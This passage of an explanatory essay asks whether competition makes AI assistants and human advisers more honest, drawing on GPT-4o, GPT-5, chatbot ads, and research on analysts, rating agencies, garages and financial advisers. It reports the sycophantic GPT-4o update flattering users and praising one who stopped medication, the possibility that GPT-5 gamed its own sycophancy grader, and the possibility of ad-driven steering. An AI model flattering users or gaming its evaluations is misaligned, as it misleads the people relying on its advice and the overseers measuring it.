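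Neither experiment needed a rival company. El and Zou trained their models on comparisons between two of each model's own drafts, which a monopolist could also do. Competition could add pressure to train models this way. The only restriction El and Zou encountered came from OpenAI, which blocked them from training GPT-4o-mini on their election texts but had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

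### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave users' approval more weight when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a reported case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

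OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' judgment.

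Like the reward, the trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it could miss the same faults. The problem became apparent within two days of wider use. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its checks.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released that August, by scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on the company's sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

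OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but many users were unhappy with the change, and OpenAI announced the older model's return just over 24 hours later, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. The company also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

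OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a #keep4o campaign. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure is a poor measure of how many people missed its manner, because OpenAI had changed the newer models in response to GPT-4o's fans. They had told the company that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and used it to develop creative ideas, so flattery wasn't the only reason they were loyal to it.

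Users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Making it warmer may also make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warm can have both effects. In their own tests of 14 models, putting a description of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average.

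It is hard to say how much competition contributed to this. A monopolist would also want satisfied users, and thumbs-up clicks are an easy way to measure satisfaction. Competition probably mattered more in August, when subscribers who missed GPT-4o could have switched to a rival, but OpenAI's account mentions only their feedback and not its rivals. Conlon and Schwardmann's audit of 102 models found no rise in flattery since 2024, which suggests that competition isn't steadily pushing companies toward more of it.

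### Advertising beside the answer

Advertising gives a company a stake in what its users buy, an incentive closer to the clinic's commission. ChatGPT has carried ads since early 2026, and they help pay for its free version. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

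Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) describes an analysis that found ads on nearly a third of commercial search terms. In October, Google extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google also plans to show ads in the Gemini app and to use people's conversations to detect when they might want to buy something.

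Before launching ads, OpenAI promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Google promises to clearly label ads in AI Mode. A label shows a patient which part of the page a clinic paid for, but not whether the rest is impartial.

There is some evidence that the answers are separate from the ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes ChatGPT's replies while another reads the conversation and picks the ads. However, it gives a technical reason for the separation, which is to prevent a fault in the advertising system from delaying a reply. In the analysis of AI Mode, Google's answers rarely cited advertisers.

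Even complete separation would leave the company with a motive to steer its assistant's advice. A clinic will pay to appear beside an answer about treatments, but probably not beside one that recommends two weeks of rest. If the company rewarded its assistant for any measure that rises with advertising revenue, the assistant could learn to favor the first answer without seeing an ad. Neither the labels nor the separate systems rule this out, because they don't reveal what the company rewards in training. A second assistant wouldn't help much if it also depended on advertising, because its maker would have the same motive.

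OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a more open kind of steering. The company is testing "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an ad talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors, so they know whom it represents.

Competition only partly explains the ads. Companies that compete for users with free assistants have to pay for them somehow, but a monopolist would want advertising revenue too. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, found four paid placements in a single AI Mode answer two weeks after Google said AI Mode earns less.

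### Selling honesty

Ads in one assistant also let its rivals attract users by promising to have none. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping ads into personal advice. A monopolist would have no reason to make such a promise, so this is probably the clearest case of competition working in the user's favor. Users can partly check whether the promise is kept, because they would notice an ad, though not a hidden commission.

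An assistant without ads can still flatter users, and promises of honesty are much harder to check than promises about ads. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an AI that seeks the truth, but any company could say this about any model, so the claim is weak evidence of honesty.

Published tests could help support such claims. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are a start, but OpenAI designed the test, graded the answers and trained the model to lower its sycophancy score. The model may have scored well partly because it learned what the grader looks for. Users can compare companies only if their models are given the same test, and a rival has a reason to provide one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages that push a model to agree with the user, and labeled each claim in them so that justified agreement doesn't count as flattery. Their grader matched the majority of human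 judges on 92% of the 299 answers checked.

Business customers have the strongest reason to pay for accuracy. A firm that uses an assistant to check invoices loses money whenever the assistant approves a wrong one. The firm can also test several assistants on old invoices before signing a contract. OpenAI sells to businesses and developers as well as to consumers, so it would lose business customers if its model agreed with everything.

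That pressure may not affect the advice the back-pain patient gets, because a company can give its consumer app a different model or personality from the one it sells to businesses. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, for example, it left the model available to developers. Training a model to catch wrong invoices might also make it more willing to tell a patient that she is wrong about her back, but she has no old cases to test the model on.

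## Has competition made human advisers more honest?

AI advisers have not competed for long enough to produce much evidence, but human advisers have competed for customers for decades. In a few markets, researchers have compared advisers who faced more rivals with similar advisers who faced fewer. Competition made stock analysts less biased, but it seems to have made credit ratings and car inspections more lenient.

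### Stock analysts who lose a rival

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. Investors want accurate forecasts, but the companies want optimistic ones and may take their investment-banking business elsewhere if an analyst disappoints them. An analyst's career depends on pleasing both, and forecasts are too high on average.

Comparing companies that many analysts follow with companies that few follow would be misleading, because analysts tend to avoid companies they have nothing good to say about. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) avoids this problem by studying mergers of brokerage houses. When two houses that both follow an oil company merge, they usually keep only one of their two oil analysts. The oil company then has one fewer analyst, for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

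The study covers 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 companies. Hong and Kacperczyk measured bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price. They compared the change in bias after each merger with the change for similar companies that the merging houses had not both covered.

The average bias was 2.8%, so forecasts for a $50 share were about $1.40 too high. Losing one analyst raised the bias by 0.13 percentage points, or 6.5 cents on a $50 share. The effect was much larger where there were few analysts to begin with.

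| Analysts before the merger | Increase in average bias | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 points | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 points | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03 points (could be chance) | 1.5 cents |

The overall estimate is imprecise, but average bias rose after 12 of the 15 mergers. It also rose by 0.11 points among analysts at houses that had not merged, so the firing of pessimistic analysts at merging houses can't fully explain the increase.

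Hong and Kacperczyk suggest two reasons why competition reduces bias. With more analysts, there is a better chance that one of them is independent enough to publish bad news, and the others then have to follow. It also costs a company more to keep all of them friendly. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. Other analysts soon reported the same problems. Until then the bad news had stayed hidden, even though more than 20 analysts covered Citibank. Competition reduced bias but did not come close to removing it. The average company in the study had 21 analysts, and their forecasts were still too high by 2.8% of the share price.

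Adding a rival also seems to make advisers more honest. Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied Estimize, a website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. When Estimize added a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for it became less biased, especially if few analysts already covered it and if Estimize's own forecasts were accurate. Their longer-term forecasts and recommendations did not become less biased, so a rival seems to reduce bias only in the kind of advice it also gives.

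### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. Investors once paid rating agencies for these grades. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easy to share ratings without paying, the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead. Investors now get ratings free, and the issuers who pay for them want high ones so they can borrow more cheaply.

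Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether the two older agencies changed their ratings more where Fitch gained more.

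When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had an S&P rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, or one in nine when each company is compared only with itself over time. Investors could allow for a uniform rise if they knew about it, just as the back-pain patient can allow for a known commission. But the ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe enough for cautious investors. Where Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These ratios are rough, because fewer than 200 companies in the data defaulted.

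One possible reason is that issuers shop for ratings. Suppose every agency is honest, but each has a 30% chance of rating a certain bond too high by mistake. If the issuer can see all the ratings and publish only the best, the chance that investors see one that is too high is 30% with one agency, 51% with two and 66% with three. Agencies that know this have a reason to inflate their ratings deliberately. Becker and Milbourn describe a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro in which agencies inflate more when more investors take ratings at face value, and competition makes the problem worse.

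However, Becker and Milbourn doubt that ratings shopping explains their results. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating. Shopping is more plausible for complex products such as mortgage-backed securities, because an issuer can prevent a rating by withholding the information an agency needs.

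They think it more likely that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency expects its reputation to bring in $100 million in future profit. Inflating one rating would earn it $8 million now, with a 10% chance of ruining that reputation. The expected cost is $10 million, so the agency stays honest. If a new rival halves its future profit, the expected cost falls to $5 million, and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

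Rivals can also make a rating agency more honest, because customers can leave an agency with a bad reputation only if they have somewhere else to go. It's also unclear whether the older agencies had less to lose, since Moody's revenue grew fivefold between 1997 and 2007. Becker and Milbourn reply that most of the growth came from complex products rather than corporate bonds, and that in a market of any given size, more competition still means less profit to protect.

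The larger doubt is whether Fitch's growth caused the change at all. Fitch did not expand into industries at random, and whatever attracted it to an industry might also have raised ratings there. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamine the corporate bond market with this problem in mind in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. The evidence from Fitch's growth is still weaker than the evidence from the brokerage mergers.

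Results from other rating markets are mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that stronger regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

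### Garages that pass more cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, and most drivers want their car to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared the pass rates of garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for the cars' model, age and mileage and for the area.

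Each additional rival was associated with an increase of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to turning about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

The study compares garages in different places rather than the same garages as their number of rivals changes, so garages with many neighbors might differ in some other way. But Bennett and colleagues found the effect only where garages could lose customers. Garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbors. Competition also did not significantly change the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

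The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete, and a car with too many incomplete checks can't pass. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. Better repairs or more careful drivers would be very unlikely to cause such a sharp break between model years.

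Garages have a strong motive to be lenient, because the test fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. With no rivals nearby, new garages had a slightly lower pass rate than established ones, but their rate rose about four times as fast with each additional rival.

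Doctors have also bent the rules for customers. Bennett and colleagues describe a study by their co-author Jason Snyder, which found that competing liver-transplant centers admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to make them seem more ill and move them up the waiting list. Because rival centers did the same, patients ended up roughly where they would have been if every center had been honest.

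### Financial advisers who earn fees

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers. Some presented a mistaken strategy that suited the advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented portfolios that would earn the advisers little, including well-diversified ones with very low fees.

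The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the advisers money. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a good, cheap portfolio. Flattery can't explain this, because a flatterer would have praised the portfolio. Advisers agreed or disagreed with a client depending on which was more profitable for the adviser.

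The study did not vary the number of advisers, so it can't show whether more competition would have improved the advice. But it shows that steering can persist in a market with many advisers. Schoar suggests that honest advisers may struggle to compete when many clients know little about finance, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

### What the person choosing wants

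The table compares the four markets.

| Advice | Who chooses the adviser | Who pays | When errors come to light | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecasts | Mainly investors | Investors, indirectly | Within about a year | Less bias |
| Corporate bond ratings | The company that wants a good rating | The same company | Often years later | Higher and less informative ratings |
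| Emissions tests | The driver who wants a pass | The driver | Rarely | More passes |
| Financial advice | The client | The client, through fees | Years later, if at all | Not tested |

Competition made advisers more honest where the people choosing them wanted accuracy and soon found out who had been wrong, but less honest where the person choosing wanted a favorable verdict. Becker and Milbourn likewise use who pays and how fast feedback arrives to explain why analysts and rating agencies responded differently to competition.

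The differences in who chooses the adviser and in feedback point the same way in these markets, so comparing the markets can't show which matters more. Comparisons within a market are more useful, and they support the idea that who chooses matters. Garages were lenient only toward customers who might leave. As competition increased, ratings rose most for companies with a lot of debt, which gain the most from a good rating. The evidence on feedback is weaker. Estimize improved only short-term forecasts, whose errors show up quickly, but those were also the only forecasts it offered.

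A change in who paid for them may also have made American newspapers more objective. Hong and Kacperczyk cite research on the nineteenth century, when political parties funded many papers and got slanted coverage in return. Cheap newsprint then increased competition, and objective reporting became more profitable.

Insurance ratings are an exception to this pattern. Insurers want good ratings as much as bond issuers do, yet the quality of their ratings improved when a second agency entered the market. Adding a second agency may have a different effect from adding a third, because a second opinion can expose a careless monopolist while leaving both agencies enough profit to make their reputations worth protecting. Becker and Milbourn similarly conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest.

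Evidence from outside advice markets is more favorable to competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that competition deters corporate misconduct in general. Companies did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but the effect was significant only if they faced competitive pressure. This is compatible with the garage results if customers punish misconduct that hurts them and reward misconduct that helps them. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even markets with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct, for instance if firms respond to new rivals by specializing. A garage has little room to specialize when every driver wants a pass, but an AI company could specialize in giving honest advice.

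### The AI user's position

Unlike the bond issuer and the driver, an AI user is usually the one harmed by bad advice, which should make competition work better for her. An inflated rating harms the investors who buy the bond, and a lenient emissions test harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. But if an assistant tells the back-pain patient to book too many sessions, she wastes her own time and money.

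This changes when she wants the answer to show to somebody else. If her insurer paid for however many sessions an assistant certified, she would be in the same position as the driver and might well choose the assistant that would certify the most. The same goes for someone who wants to show the other side in a quarrel an assistant's verdict, or a company that uses an assistant to certify its accounts.

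Even when the advice is only for her, she can shop for it as an issuer shops for a rating. Suppose she hopes to hear that she needs no treatment, and each of three assistants has an independent 30% chance of wrongly saying so. If she asks all three instead of one and follows whichever gives her the answer she wants, her chance of getting that answer rises from 30% to 66%. Consulting several assistants protects her only if she takes the unwelcome answers seriously.

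Like the driver, a person using an AI assistant hears the verdict before she decides whether to come back. If she pays for a subscription, the company selling it has the same reason as the garage to keep her happy. If advertisers pay, her position is closer to that of the financial adviser's client.

An AI assistant's user is like the investor when she wants a correct answer and will soon know whether she got one, as a programmer does. But the investor can also compare advisers. Analysts forecast the same number for the same company, and the company later publishes the actual figure. By contrast, an assistant's advice about a user's back is private and concerns a case that no other user shares. If a rival gives her better advice, nobody else finds out, so the first assistant's reputation doesn't suffer.

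Investors don't always want accuracy either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because investors also dislike downgrades. A downgrade helps someone deciding whether to buy a bond, but it lowers the price of a bond she already owns. Likewise, a patient who has paid for 40 sessions may not want to hear that she needed only 16.
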